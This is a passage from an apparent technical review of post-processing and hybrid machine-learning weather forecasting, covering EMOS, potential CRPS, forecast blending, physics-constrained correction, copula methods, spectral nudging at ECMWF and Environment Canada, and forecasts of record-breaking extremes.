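Lakatos then supplied over 40 predictors, including the station's position, its altitude, and forecasts of other variables. For temperature, the simple network came within 1% of an extended version of local EMOS. A transformer, a network that relates every station to every other, was 3% better than EMOS.

The networks had a larger advantage at stations whose observations Lakatos had withheld from training. The transformer's CRPS for temperature at these stations was 0.87 °C, against 1.07 °C for local EMOS, which had to use coefficients from another station. A network that linked stations within 50 km of each other did badly at the withheld station on the Feldberg, 1,490 m up in the Black Forest, probably because its links ignored altitude. A version of EMOS fitted to groups of similar stations forecast wind at the withheld stations better than the simple network and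 the transformer did.

The French weather service, Météo-France, was already running learned post-processing on an industrial scale in 2020. Taillardat (2020) explained in the talk *From research to applications* that it used quantile regression forests, which consist of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past forecasts into groups by criteria such as whether the ensemble mean was above 10 °C. A new forecast falls into one group in each tree, and the observations that followed the similar past forecasts in those groups form the new probability distribution.

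Météo-France had a separate forest for every station, lead time and starting time, about 260,000 in all for 2,000 stations in western Europe. Running them took 12 minutes on 3 supercomputer nodes, and spreading the corrected temperatures over a 1 km grid took another 12 minutes on 3 nodes. The physics-based ensemble took an hour on 205 nodes, so the correction added less than 1% to the computing.

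A forest can only reuse observations from its training data, which is a problem in a heatwave. *From research to applications* (Taillardat and Mestre, 2020), the paper that accompanies the talk, describes a version for temperature that uses the forecast's departures from normal to predict hot and cold spells better. For hourly rain, the service fitted a distribution with a long upper tail to the forest's output. The CRPS of hourly rain fell by a third, but the CRPS of daily totals, which also depend on how the corrected hours fit together, fell by only 3%.

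### Wind at 9,246 stations

Kocsis and Baran applied EMOS and quantile regression to forecasts of wind 10 m above the ground from ECMWF's two ensembles, the IFS and the first operational version of AIFS ENS. Their data run from 1 July to 30 November 2025 and cover lead times of 1 to 15 days. They kept the 9,246 of 16,367 stations that had nearly complete records.

Before correction, the CRPS of AIFS ENS was about 4% worse than that of the IFS at all lead times. After correction with EMOS, the IFS was significantly better only up to day 4 and at day 15. From day 5 to day 12, AIFS ENS was better by a margin small enough to be due to chance. Quantile regression narrowed the gap similarly but left the IFS with a slightly larger advantage than EMOS did.

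| Forecasts compared | CRPS of AIFS ENS relative to the IFS | Stations with a significant difference | IFS better, as a share of those stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, raw | 4.6% worse | 64% | 55% |
| Day 1, after EMOS | 2.7% worse | 25% | 71% |
| Day 10, raw | 3.7% worse | 53% | 56% |
| Day 10, after EMOS | 0.1% better | 16% | 50% |

The station counts are more informative than the averages. At day 1, the raw forecasts differed significantly at nearly two-thirds of the stations, and AIFS ENS was better at almost half of these. Much of the raw difference therefore seems to come from local errors that favour different systems at different stations, and EMOS removes this kind of error. Kocsis and Baran tested each direction at the 5% level, so about 10% of stations would show a significant difference even if the two systems were equally good. By day 10, the share of stations where the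 corrected forecasts differ significantly is not far above that.

The IFS kept its lead in the first four days after correction. Its grid spacing is about 9 km, compared with about 30 km for AIFS ENS, and Kocsis and Baran think this may partly explain why the raw IFS forecasts were better. It could also explain why the lead was limited to the first four days. EMOS can correct for a coastal station being windier than forecast, but it can't determine from a coarse forecast whether a narrow band of strong wind will cross the station at noon. A finer model has a chance of predicting that a day or two ahead. Nobody can predict such detail a week ahead, so the finer grid no longer helps.

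Both raw ensembles scored worse than climatology, which here was an ensemble made of the station's last 50 wind observations. A constant local error is enough to cause this. At a sheltered station where the wind varies evenly between 1 and 3 m/s, for example, climatology has an average CRPS of 0.33 m/s. A forecast that gets every rise and fall right but is always 1 m/s too high has a CRPS of 1 m/s, and subtracting 1 m/s would make it perfect. The raw ensembles also had too little spread, especially in the first days. After correction, all the forecasts were significantly better than climatology up to day 11. Correcting the forecast therefore mattered much more to a user at a weather station than the choice of ensemble.

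The result for the raw forecasts may not hold elsewhere. In ECMWF's own evaluation, which used different stations and covered February to September 2024, AIFS ENS forecast wind better than the IFS in the tropics and the northern extratropics. Kocsis and Baran's sample is also mostly northern, with 81% of the stations north of 20°N. At every lead time, AIFS ENS after EMOS was significantly better at more of the 799 tropical stations than the IFS was, for example at 14% against 5% on day 10.

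The scores also cover only the 79 days from 13 September, because the first 60 days went into training. That leaves out most of the year and makes small differences hard to detect, so the systems may differ even where the gap is not significant. Kocsis and Baran chose simple corrections because they had so little data. ECMWF has since upgraded both ensembles.

### Temperature points the other way

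Wessel and colleagues found that, for temperature over land, uncorrected learned ensembles still beat the corrected IFS ensemble. At a lead time of three days, correction with EMOS improved the CRPS of the IFS ensemble by 14%. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 was 25% better than the raw IFS, and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, was 17% better. That put WeatherNext 2 about 13% ahead of the corrected IFS and WeatherGen about 3% ahead.

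By these figures, removing systematic errors closes a little over half of the gap between the IFS and WeatherNext 2. The rest may remain because WeatherNext 2 predicts the weather better, or only because it corrects systematic errors better than EMOS can.

This test put the IFS at a greater disadvantage than the wind test did. Wessel and colleagues fitted EMOS to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to forecasts from 2022, by which time ECMWF had upgraded the model. Kocsis and Baran refitted EMOS every day. The IFS ensemble also still had a grid spacing of about 18 km in 2022.

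The choice of reference matters even more. The scores compare forecasts with ECMWF's operational analysis, and the developers of both learned models had fine-tuned them on such analyses. The fine-tuning acts like a built-in correction towards the analysis, which may differ from station measurements. Wessel and colleagues used station data only for heat extremes, where the learned ensembles still beat the raw IFS, but by less. Wind and temperature may really behave differently, but the two studies can't establish that because they differ in stations, years, model versions and references.

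### Giving every model the same correction

In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) propose the potential CRPS, a way to compare single forecasts such as those from GraphCast and HRES. They apply the same correction to every model's forecasts, turn them into probabilities, and score those with the CRPS.

The correction assumes only that a higher forecast should never mean a lower chance of a high outcome. Suppose a model forecast winds of 4, 5, 6 and 7 m/s on four days, and the observed wind exceeded 5 m/s on the second and fourth. Based on these days alone, the chance of exceeding 5 m/s would be 100% for a forecast of 5 and 0% for a forecast of 6, which violates the assumption. The method averages those two days, so the chances for the four forecasts become 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. Repeating this for every possible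 wind speed gives a full probability distribution for each forecast.

Only the order of the forecasts matters. If the model had forecast 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5 m/s, the probabilities would be the same. Shrinking all of a model's forecasts towards the average therefore neither helps nor hurts its results.

Gneiting and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated weather whose true distribution they knew. They treated the distribution's mean, its median and the value that only one outcome in ten exceeds as forecasts from three competing models. The mean had the lowest squared error and the median the lowest absolute error, while the third forecast did much worse on both. All three had the same potential CRPS of 3.52, as they should, because each contains the same information.

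The next comparison used real forecasts for 2020 of pressure, temperature and wind on a 1.5-degree grid. All models started from ECMWF's operational analysis and were scored against it. GraphCast had a better potential CRPS than HRES and Pangu-Weather for every variable and lead time. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but did worse on temperature. When the learned models started from ERA5 instead, the temperature ranking depended on which analysis the forecasts were scored against.

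The correction doesn't remove one disadvantage of HRES. HRES is a single realisation, so it includes unpredictable detail, and reordering or shrinking the forecasts can't separate this noise from the predictable part. Suppose half the variance of a quantity is predictable and a physics-based model is perfect. The conditional mean then correlates with the outcome at 0.71, but a single run of the perfect model correlates at only 0.5. With normal distributions and the best possible correction, the single run's CRPS is 22% worse than the conditional mean's. So some of GraphCast's lead over HRES may still come from averaging, even after correction.

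### Potential and delivered skill

A more common objection is that the potential CRPS uses the observations twice, once to fit the correction and again to score it. In the four-day example, hindsight produced a 0% chance on one day and a 100% chance on another, which no forecaster could have known to issue. The real calculations use about 730 forecasts at each grid point, which makes this advantage much smaller but doesn't remove it.

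Gneiting and colleagues accept that this makes the score slightly too good. They also argue that a correction based on one number makes it too poor, because weather services have better tools. To see whether the two effects cancel, they compared the potential CRPS of HRES with the actual CRPS of ECMWF's operational ensemble. The two were close across the globe. The potential score was somewhat too good one day ahead and too poor at seven and ten days, when an ensemble helps most.

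That is good evidence that the size of the score is realistic, but the ranking of the models could still depend on hindsight. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tested this on Pangu-Weather and HRES in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, using a version of the score that gives extra weight to extremes. They fitted the correction to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. Both models scored worse than with hindsight, as the mathematics guarantees, but by similar proportions at most thresholds, and their ranking largely stayed the same.

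Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026), in *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, corrected forecasts of African rainfall and scored them on years left out of the fit. For ensembles they corrected the mean, so the IFS was not at the disadvantage of being represented by a single run. Among locations where the difference was significant, GraphCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, were about 5% better than the IFS at the median location. Machine-learning models can therefore keep an advantage after statistical correction, at least when scored against the satellite and gauge estimates used in this study.

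A correction that performs well on new data can still give inexact probabilities. *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Biegert, Resin and colleagues, 2026) reports that probabilities from this type of correction cluster at simple fractions such as 1/2 and 1/3, like the 50% in the example. This happens because the method averages over small groups of past days. The usual histograms are too coarse to show the clusters. Smoothing the distributions removed them and hardly changed the CRPS, but it introduced different calibration errors.

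The potential CRPS, like the ordinary CRPS, evaluates forecasts of one variable at one place and time, and Gneiting and colleagues say that it doesn't address physical consistency.

### An unchanged post-processing system in Australia

A more practical question for a weather service is whether its existing correction system works on a learned model. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology tested this with AIFS Single before ECMWF made the model operational. Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*. They converted the model's output to a suitable format and fed it into IMPROVER, the system the Bureau already used for HRES and the IFS ensemble, and changed none of the settings.

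IMPROVER interpolates a forecast to hourly steps and a 2.4 km grid, and adjusts temperature for the difference between the model's altitude and the real altitude. It then subtracts the average error of the past 30 days at each grid point. To get probabilities from a single forecast, it uses "fuzzy" thresholds, so a forecast of 29.5 °C gives a probability between 0% and 100% of exceeding 30 °C, depending on how close it is to that threshold. Finally, it compares past probabilities with how often the events occurred. If events given a 70% chance occurred only 55% of the time, a new forecast of 70% becomes 55%.

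Trotta and colleagues checked forecasts up to ten days ahead at 569 Australian weather stations from April to July 2024. IMPROVER improved AIFS about as much as it improved the physics-based forecasts, and in some cases a corrected forecast was as accurate as a raw one made a few days closer to the event. The three corrected systems had similar errors for the first few days, after which AIFS was clearly more accurate than HRES for temperature and dew point.

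The correction also restored detail to the smooth AIFS temperature maps, which then looked about as fine-grained as those from HRES. IMPROVER can add this detail because it comes from fixed features of the landscape, such as cold valleys, but it can't restore a front that the learned model has blurred.

### Why a weaker forecast can improve a blend

Once correction has made two forecasts about equally good, combining them may help more than choosing one. Trotta and colleagues made one blend from HRES and the IFS ensemble and another that also included AIFS. They fitted the weights on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The blend with AIFS was significantly better overall for temperature, dew point and wind, in both squared error and CRPS. Adding AIFS also helped where AIFS alone was less accurate than one of the other forecasts.

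The reason is that errors partly cancel when they differ. Let two unbiased forecasts have typical errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, with *s*₁ the smaller, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. A blend that gives weight *w* to the weaker forecast has a mean squared error of

$$(1-w)^2 s_1^2 + w^2 s_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,s_1 s_2 .$$

Giving the weaker forecast a little weight reduces this whenever *r* is less than *s*₁/*s*₂.

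Suppose two forecasts have errors of 2.0 °C and 2.2 °C. Blending them reduces the error only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.91, the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. At a correlation of 0.6, the best blend gives the weaker forecast a weight of 38% and has an error of 1.87 °C, 7% less than the better forecast alone. At a correlation of 0.95, giving the weaker forecast any weight makes the blend worse than the better forecast alone.

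HRES and the IFS ensemble come from the same physics-based model and share many of its errors. In the Australian test, blending only those two gave about the same CRPS as the better one alone. AIFS also starts from an ECMWF analysis, but it computes the forecast from that analysis differently. Trotta and colleagues credit the gain to this diversity, although they didn't report how strongly the errors correlate.

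Lakatos found the same effect between two corrections of a single ensemble. At stations with past observations, the CRPS for temperature was 0.782 °C for local EMOS, 0.760 °C for the transformer and 0.734 °C for a weighted combination of the two. At the withheld stations, where EMOS was much weaker, the combination with the same weights was slightly worse than the transformer alone. Separate weights for low, medium and high stations restored a small gain.

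Blending tends to worsen calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, two well-calibrated forecasters might rely on partly different evidence. When both give an 80% chance of rain, their combined evidence is stronger than either's alone, so it rains on more than 80% of those days. The average of their forecasts is still 80%. Blends of probabilities therefore tend to be too cautious, and in the Australian test the blend of three was less sharp than the blend of two. Trotta and colleagues expect that recalibrating the blend would correct this. The IMPROVER software could already recalibrate blends, but the Bureau's operational version didn't yet do so.

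## When several variables must fit together

Separate regressions for temperature and dew point can produce a pair of values that can't both be right. Suppose they give 10.0 °C for the temperature at a station and 10.4 °C for the dew point. Together, the two values determine the relative humidity:

$$RH = 100\,\exp\!\left(\frac{a\,T_d}{b+T_d}-\frac{a\,T}{b+T}\right)$$

Here *T* is the temperature and *T*<sub>d</sub> the dew point, both in °C. The Swiss weather service, MeteoSwiss, uses *a* = 17.368 and *b* = 238.83 above freezing. The resulting relative humidity is 102.7%, but air near the ground practically never goes above 100%. The temperature and dew point may each be within half a degree of what the station later measures, so neither regression is bad on its own. The inconsistency becomes a problem when a program uses both values together, for example to forecast fog.

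### Equations inside the correction

Zanetta, Nerini and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-constrained deep learning postprocessing of temperature and humidity*, built this formula into a neural network that corrects forecasts for 131 Swiss stations. It corrects temperature, dew point, pressure, relative humidity and the mixing ratio, which is the mass of water vapour per kilogram of dry air. Two equations link these five quantities, so only three can vary freely.

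The network therefore predicts only temperature, pressure and the gap between temperature and dew point. It sets any negative gap to zero, and a final layer calculates the other quantities from the equations. As a result, the dew point can't exceed the temperature, and the humidity is always consistent with both.

Zanetta and colleagues trained the network on the averages of a 21-member physics-based ensemble from 2017 to 2022, for lead times of 3 to 24 hours. They compared it with a network without constraints, one whose loss function penalised violations of the equations, and one to which they applied the equations only after training. The table gives the average absolute errors on data kept out of training.

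| Network | Temperature | Dew point | Relative humidity | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 1.355 °C | 1.514 °C | 8.74 points | Yes |
| Equations in the final layer | 1.340 °C | 1.517 °C | 8.68 points | None |
| Penalty in the loss | 1.343 °C | 1.501 °C | 8.72 points | Fewer |
| Equations applied after training | 1.356 °C | 1.530 °C | 8.91 points | None |

Enforcing consistency barely reduced accuracy. Applying the equations only after training gave the worst humidity forecasts, probably because the training did not account for how errors in temperature and dew point combine. For example, a true temperature of 10 °C and a dew point of 8 °C give a relative humidity of 87%. If both forecasts are one degree too high, the calculated humidity is still 87%, but if the temperature is one degree too high and the dew point one degree too low, it drops to 76%. A loss function that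 scores only temperature and dew point rates both forecasts equally.

The constraints helped slightly when training data were scarce. With about 200 samples per station, the unconstrained network broke the equations more often, while the one with the equations in its final layer seemed to lose a little less accuracy. But when Zanetta and colleagues left summer out of the training data and tested on summer, the constraints made no difference to the errors in hot weather. Their networks also had larger temperature errors than an operational product of the German weather service, about 1.35 °C against 1.01 °C, though that product also uses recent station measurements. Making a more accurate system consistent might reduce its accuracy more.

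The output rules for rain and cloud that ECMWF later added to AIFS work the same way. Zanetta and colleagues hoped to extend their method from single forecasts to probabilities. That is harder, partly because many of the relations that matter to users, such as the one between rainfall in neighbouring valleys, have no equation.

### Rain in two river basins

EMOS and similar methods produce a separate probability distribution for each place, variable and hour. A flood forecaster also needs to know how the values are related across places, variables and hours.

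Suppose two neighbouring basins drain into the same river, which floods when their combined rainfall exceeds 30 mm. After correction, the four equally likely amounts are 4, 8, 12 and 20 mm in basin A and 3, 6, 9 and 15 mm in basin B. Only 20 mm in A and 15 mm in B together cause a flood. The chance of that pair is about 6% if rainfall in the two basins is independent, but 25% if their wettest outcomes always coincide, even though the forecast for each basin is the same in both cases.

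Ensemble copula coupling takes the missing information from the raw ensemble. (A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes how the variables depend on each other.) The method ranks the raw members in each basin, then gives each member the corrected value with the same rank:

| Member | Raw rain in A and B | Ranks in A and B | Corrected rain in A and B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
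| 1 | 5 and 4 mm | 3 and 3 | 12 and 9 mm | 21 mm |
| 2 | 1 and 2 mm | 1 and 2 | 4 and 6 mm | 10 mm |
| 3 | 9 and 7 mm | 4 and 4 | 20 and 15 mm | 35 mm |
| 4 | 3 and 1 mm | 2 and 1 | 8 and 3 mm | 11 mm |

Member 3 was the wettest in both basins, so it gets the highest corrected value in each, and the flood risk is 25%. The correction determines the amounts, while the raw ensemble, in which no member reached 30 mm, determines only their order.

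The Schaake shuffle, which hydrologists developed for river forecasting, takes the order from past observations. The forecaster picks as many past dates as there are samples, usually from the same season, and ranks the rain that fell in each basin on those dates. Suppose the wettest of four past dates in A was the second wettest in B, and the wettest in B was the second wettest in A. Then 20 mm is paired with 9 mm and 12 mm with 15 mm, and no total exceeds 30 mm. With four samples the result depends heavily on which dates the forecaster picked, but real applications use dozens.

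Ensemble copula coupling can reflect today's weather, such as a front that will cross both basins or a shower that will hit only one. But it also copies the raw ensemble's errors in how places vary together. In the sea-level experiment by Howard and Barnes, learned ensembles captured the links between tide gauges less well than random draws from past years did. For an ensemble like that, the Schaake shuffle would be the safer choice. It also works with a single forecast such as AIFS Single, whereas ensemble copula coupling needs several members to rank.

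Both methods can also link successive hours, which matters for rain totals. Météo-France's hourly rain forecasts use a variant of ensemble copula coupling that Taillardat and Mestre designed to give more realistic totals over longer periods.

Reordering doesn't enforce physical laws, though. If the corrected temperatures are 10, 12 and 14 °C and the corrected dew points 10.4, 11 and 12 °C, every order leaves the 10 °C sample with a dew point above its temperature. A service that needs both kinds of consistency has to use equations where they exist and reordering for the rest.

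### Learned fields as input to other models

Some of the meteorologists whom Martin and Lin interviewed worried about river, ocean and air-quality models that take weather forecasts as input. One reason for concern is that the output of such models is rarely proportional to their input. A simple river model might assume that snow releases 4 mm of meltwater a day for every degree above freezing. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be −4 °C or +4 °C, the melt will be 0 or 16 mm, and 8 mm on average. The temperature forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0 °C, which gives no melt. Running the river model once for each member of an ensemble avoids this error, provided the members are realistic.

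Inconsistent input also causes problems for a model that solves the equations of motion. If the winds don't balance the pressure field, the model adjusts by producing gravity waves, ripples of rising and sinking air unrelated to the weather being forecast. Regional models can have this problem throughout a forecast because they cover a limited area and constantly need wind, temperature and moisture values along its edges. Shipway and colleagues list learned global forecasts as one possible source of these values.

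Learned models also omit many variables that other models need. The version of GraphCast that Canadian researchers have used forecasts six variables on 13 pressure levels and five near the surface, every six hours. It doesn't forecast cloud, sunlight or snow cover. Operational physics-based models produce hundreds of fields, many of them hourly. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026), which runs the Canadian weather service, considers current learned models unsuitable for operational needs on their own because they forecast too few variables.

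Machine-learning forecasts may also be inconsistent from one time to the next. *Improving Typhoon Predictions by Integrating Data-Driven Machine Learning Models with Physics Models* (2024) used Pangu-Weather forecasts every six hours to guide a physics-based model. The Pangu-Weather forecasts' agreement with ERA5 improved briefly about every 24 hours, because Pangu-Weather uses separate networks for long and short steps and the 24-hour network accumulates less error. Part of the change from hour 18 to hour 24 therefore comes from switching networks. Someone reading a map wouldn't notice this, but another model that uses the forecasts as input will treat it as a real change in the weather.

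Developers can add missing variables to the learned system. For example, ECMWF introduced a stream of ocean-wave products for its learned ensemble on 12 May 2026. Developers can also have a physics-based model complete the forecast and use the learned model only for what it does best.

### Nudging the large scales

Spectral nudging does this by running the learned forecast first and then a physics-based forecast that is gently pulled towards it. The word "spectral" refers to splitting each field into waves of different lengths. Only the long waves feel the pull. For each of them, the physics-based model gets one extra term:

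$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial t} = \text{physics} - \frac{X - X_{\text{learned}}}{\tau}$$

Here *X* is a quantity such as temperature, and *τ* is 12 hours in both the Canadian and the ECMWF versions. If a large mass of air is 3 °C colder in the physics-based model than in the learned forecast, the extra term warms it by 0.25 °C an hour at first. With nothing else acting, the difference would fall to 37% of its initial value after 12 hours. If the model's physics also cools the air by 0.05 °C an hour relative to the learned forecast, the difference settles at 0.6 °C. On large scales, the result is a compromise between the two forecasts, while fronts, showers and mountain winds develop from the model's equations.

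Husain, Separovic and colleagues (2024) found in *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill* that within a day, GraphCast's patterns about 1,000 km across had lost more than a tenth of their strength. By days three to five, the loss reached patterns of about 2,500 km. At larger scales, GraphCast's forecasts kept their strength and beat those of the Canadian physics-based model, GEM, especially at longer lead times. Husain and colleagues therefore nudged GEM only towards GraphCast's largest patterns, so the detail blurred by training on squared error never entered the forecast.

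Husain and colleagues did not nudge GEM's humidity toward GraphCast's. Average moisture in ERA5, on which GraphCast was trained, differs from that in the Canadian analyses, so the nudging could have upset GEM's cloud and rain schemes. *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting* (2025), which combined a typhoon model with FuXi, also left humidity out, because including it would have made the forecast storms weaker.

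Both projects also left the lowest 1.5 km or so of the atmosphere alone. Learned models with 13 levels have too few there to describe how temperature and wind change near the ground. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, tried three ways round this at ECMWF:

- Interpolating the 13 levels to the 137 levels of the IFS added 25–30% to the cost of the run, and made forecasts worse in tropical regions with low sheets of cloud.
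- A network trained to do the interpolation avoided that cost and the cloud problem, but its errors near the ground were still too large for nudging there.
- A special version of AIFS that forecasts all 137 levels directly gave the best forecasts in the first days and added only 13%.

The special version has a grid spacing of about 120 km, much coarser than that of the operational AIFS. This resolution is sufficient because the nudging only affects features larger than about 2,000 km.

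ECMWF traced errors in tropical pressure to its linear interpolation between learned fields six hours apart. The sun's heating sets up a tide in the atmosphere, with two crests on opposite sides of the globe that follow the sun westwards. In six hours the tide moves a quarter of the way round the Earth, so every crest ends up where a trough was. Halfway between two fields, interpolation averages crests with troughs, and the tide disappears. The errors came in through the divergent part of the wind, so the hybrid nudges only moisture-adjusted temperature and the rotating part of the wind.

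### The Canadian system in service

Husain and colleagues tested the method on 122 ten-day forecasts from the winter and summer of 2022. Seven days ahead, the nudged forecasts of the 500 hPa height over the northern hemisphere were as good as ordinary GEM forecasts made 11 hours later in winter and 8 hours later in summer. The gain for tropical winds was 26 hours or more. Winter rain and snow forecasts over North America improved, mainly through fewer false alarms, but summer rain forecasts hardly changed, probably because summer showers often depend on local conditions that the nudging doesn't adjust.

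The most interesting case is Storm Eunice, which the nudged model forecast five and a half days ahead, when both GraphCast and GEM missed it. GraphCast apparently had the right large-scale pattern for a storm but was too smooth to develop one, while GEM could develop storms but had the wrong pattern. No weighted average of the two finished forecasts would have produced the storm, because neither contained one. But this is a single case, chosen as an illustration, and all three models forecast the storm from the next starting time in the test, four days ahead.

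The hybrid ran experimentally from March 2025. According to MSC GeoMet (2026), the data service of the Meteorological Service of Canada (MSC), the hybrid replaced the purely physics-based global forecast on 26 May 2026. Its learned part is now GEML, a Canadian model built on GraphCast's published code and adapted to Canadian analyses. MSC says users get the full set of GEM variables for every hour up to 84 hours ahead, then for every third hour up to ten days.

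Official figures for the improvement differ. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Canada to launch hybrid AI weather model to strengthen forecasting* (2026) promises better forecasts at all time scales, with a six-day forecast as accurate as the old five-day one. MSC's technical notice puts the gain at about half a day on day seven, which is closer to what Husain and colleagues measured outside the tropics. *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling* (Separovic, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports a negligible improvement in the first 72 hours and a relatively small one near the surface at all lead times, so the hybrid probably makes little difference to a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Toronto.

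Improving the first three days requires nudging smaller patterns, which a blurred forecast can't supply. Separovic and colleagues therefore retrained GEML with the adjusted loss from Subich and colleagues, which doesn't reward blurring, and nudged GEM towards GEML's forecasts of shorter waves, humidity and levels closer to the ground. This reduced errors by 5–15% compared with ordinary GEM on days two to five. But from day three in winter and day six in summer, it did up to 10% worse than the version now in service. The best learned model for nudging therefore depends on the lead time. Canada aims to have hybrid versions of its kilometre-scale models in 2027 and of its global ensemble in 2028.

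### Tests at ECMWF

ECMWF's hybrid is still experimental. Polichtchouk and colleagues ran it for 644 starting dates between June 2024 and February 2026. It gained 12 to 18 hours of lead time over the IFS outside the tropics and up to a day and a half within them. It also produced fewer very bad forecasts, defined as those in which the predicted departures from normal in 500 hPa height on day six had a correlation below 0.4 with the actual departures. These fell from 6 to 3 over Europe, from 14 to 9 over North America and from 12 to 5 over East Asia, though the counts are small.

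The root-mean-square error of surface forecasts fell by up to 8% when measured against ECMWF's analysis, but typically by 3–5% against station measurements. AIFS Single still did clearly better than the hybrid on rain and on temperature 2 m above the ground. It learned the 2 m temperature directly from analyses that use station data, whereas the hybrid calculates it with the IFS's own description of soil and surface. The hybrid was better than AIFS Single on wind up to day five.

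So a user who only needs the temperature in a city would do better with AIFS Single. The hybrid is better for users who need more detail or anything AIFS doesn't forecast. In forecasts of storm Amy in October 2025, made almost five days ahead, AIFS Single was too smooth and its winds over western Scotland were too light. The hybrid had sharp gradients like those of the IFS and came closest to the analysed storm overall. Ten days ahead, its winds had as much energy at small scales as those of the IFS.

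Those energy spectra show that nudging doesn't blur the forecast, but they don't test whether the variables fit together. Most of the consistency should come from the IFS equations, which act on every variable at every step. The nudging term, however, isn't physical. It adds heat or spin to the air only because another forecast has more of it. With a 12-hour time scale, the additions are small and the rest of the model has time to adjust to them.

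Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, extended the method to 50 members. They started each IFS member from the same state as a partner in a special version of AIFS ENS, then nudged the IFS member towards that partner. This pairing carries the learned ensemble's spread into the hybrid. Members from a model trained on squared error would have too little spread for this.

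Over 207 starting dates from October 2025 to May 2026, the hybrid ensemble gained up to two days of lead time over the IFS ensemble in the tropics and about half a day elsewhere. At weather stations the improvement was only 1–3%, and tropical dew point forecasts got about 2% worse in the first six days. The hybrid and the IFS both forecast station wind much better than AIFS ENS, but AIFS ENS forecast temperature much better. Kocsis and Baran's results also favoured the physics-based ensemble for wind, although the forecasts here were not statistically corrected. Correction would probably shrink some of these differences.

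Nudging the ensemble adds about 9% to the computation needed to run the IFS. This excludes the learned forecasts, which take less than a minute per member on one graphics processor. Nearly all the added computation goes into finding the top of the troposphere at every step so that the nudging can stop there, because AIFS has no advantage higher up. Stopping at a fixed level would cut the added computation to about 1.5% but would lose much of the benefit in the tropics, where the troposphere is deepest.

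The hybrid also needs upkeep. When Polichtchouk and colleagues retrained the learned part of the single forecast without data from 2021 to 2023, the hybrid performed up to 10% worse in some respects, though it still beat the IFS. A change in how ECMWF makes its analyses could also require retraining. Some products compare today's forecast with forecasts for past dates, most of which are in the learned model's training data, so its forecasts for those dates may look better than its real-time ones. In early tests, ECMWF got good results by using ordinary IFS forecasts for the past dates instead.

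A less obvious risk is that nudging hides faults in the physics. Polichtchouk and colleagues tested this by doubling the rate at which thunderclouds in the IFS mix with the surrounding air, a change known to make large-scale forecasts worse. Nudging cut the damage to upper-level wind and temperature by about half. The damage was still easy to see, but a smaller mistake might go unnoticed. ECMWF's developers already test model changes without nudging, and they would have to keep doing so.

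### Correcting the IFS while it runs

Machine learning can also correct the physics-based model as it runs, without making it follow a second forecast. This approach builds on four-dimensional variational data assimilation (4D-Var), the method ECMWF uses to produce its analysis. The usual version assumes that the model is perfect, but weak-constraint 4D-Var allows for systematic model errors and adds a small correction at each step.

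Until recently this correction was constant over each 12-hour window and applied only in the stratosphere. Near the ground a constant correction can be useless. If the model cools the air 0.1 °C an hour too fast at night and warms it 0.1 °C an hour too fast by day, the best constant correction over a window that is half night and half day is zero, which fixes neither error. ECMWF's *How physics-based forecasts can be corrected by machine learning* describes a version that uses machine learning to vary the correction through the day and extends it to the lower atmosphere. ECMWF scheduled this for Cycle 50r1 of the IFS, which is now its operational version.

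The more ambitious plan is to keep correcting after the analysis, during the forecast. A neural network uses the model's current state to estimate the error the model is about to make in that kind of weather, then cancels it. ECMWF plans to do this in a later cycle.

Post-processing can remove many of the same errors, but only after the forecast has finished. If the model cools the air 0.1 °C an hour too fast for ten hours, post-processing can add the missing degree to the temperature. By then the model may have formed fog in the cold air, and the fog may have blocked the next morning's sun. A correction during the run stops the fog from forming, so the humidity, cloud and sunshine forecasts improve as well as the temperature forecast.

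Bonavita, who works on this project, says that its output is "still a fully consistent physical field". That slightly overstates its consistency, since the correction, like nudging, adds heat that has no physical source. But the correction is small, and the equations still produce nearly all of the forecast. In tests, the correction improved almost all variables at almost all lead times outside the tropics. Results were more mixed in the tropics, where nudging brought its largest gains.

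## Forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Learned models and statistical corrections depend on examples from the past few decades. When a place has a hotter day than any in that period, their data contain no local example of such heat, but the equations in a physics-based model still apply. Five papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether this makes learned models worse at forecasting records, and much of the disagreement is about how to score the forecasts.

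### Evidence for a ceiling

Case studies had given mixed results, so Zhang, Fischer and colleagues collected every record in one year for *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). Zhang and colleagues noted in a talk that learned models had forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but had done worse than HRES in that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

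A value in the test year counted as a record if it was hotter, colder or windier than anything in ERA5 for the same grid cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. The comparison covered 244,450 grid cells on land outside Antarctica. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of separate weather events is far smaller, because one heatwave covers many cells and can last for days.

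Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi forecast both temperature and wind more accurately than HRES at most lead times, and Pangu-Weather did so for wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three learned models at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The results for 2018, which did not include FuXi, were similar.

The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low in record heat and too high in record cold, and winds that were too weak in record wind. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only slightly, and its error on cold records hardly depended on the margin. The learned models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number.

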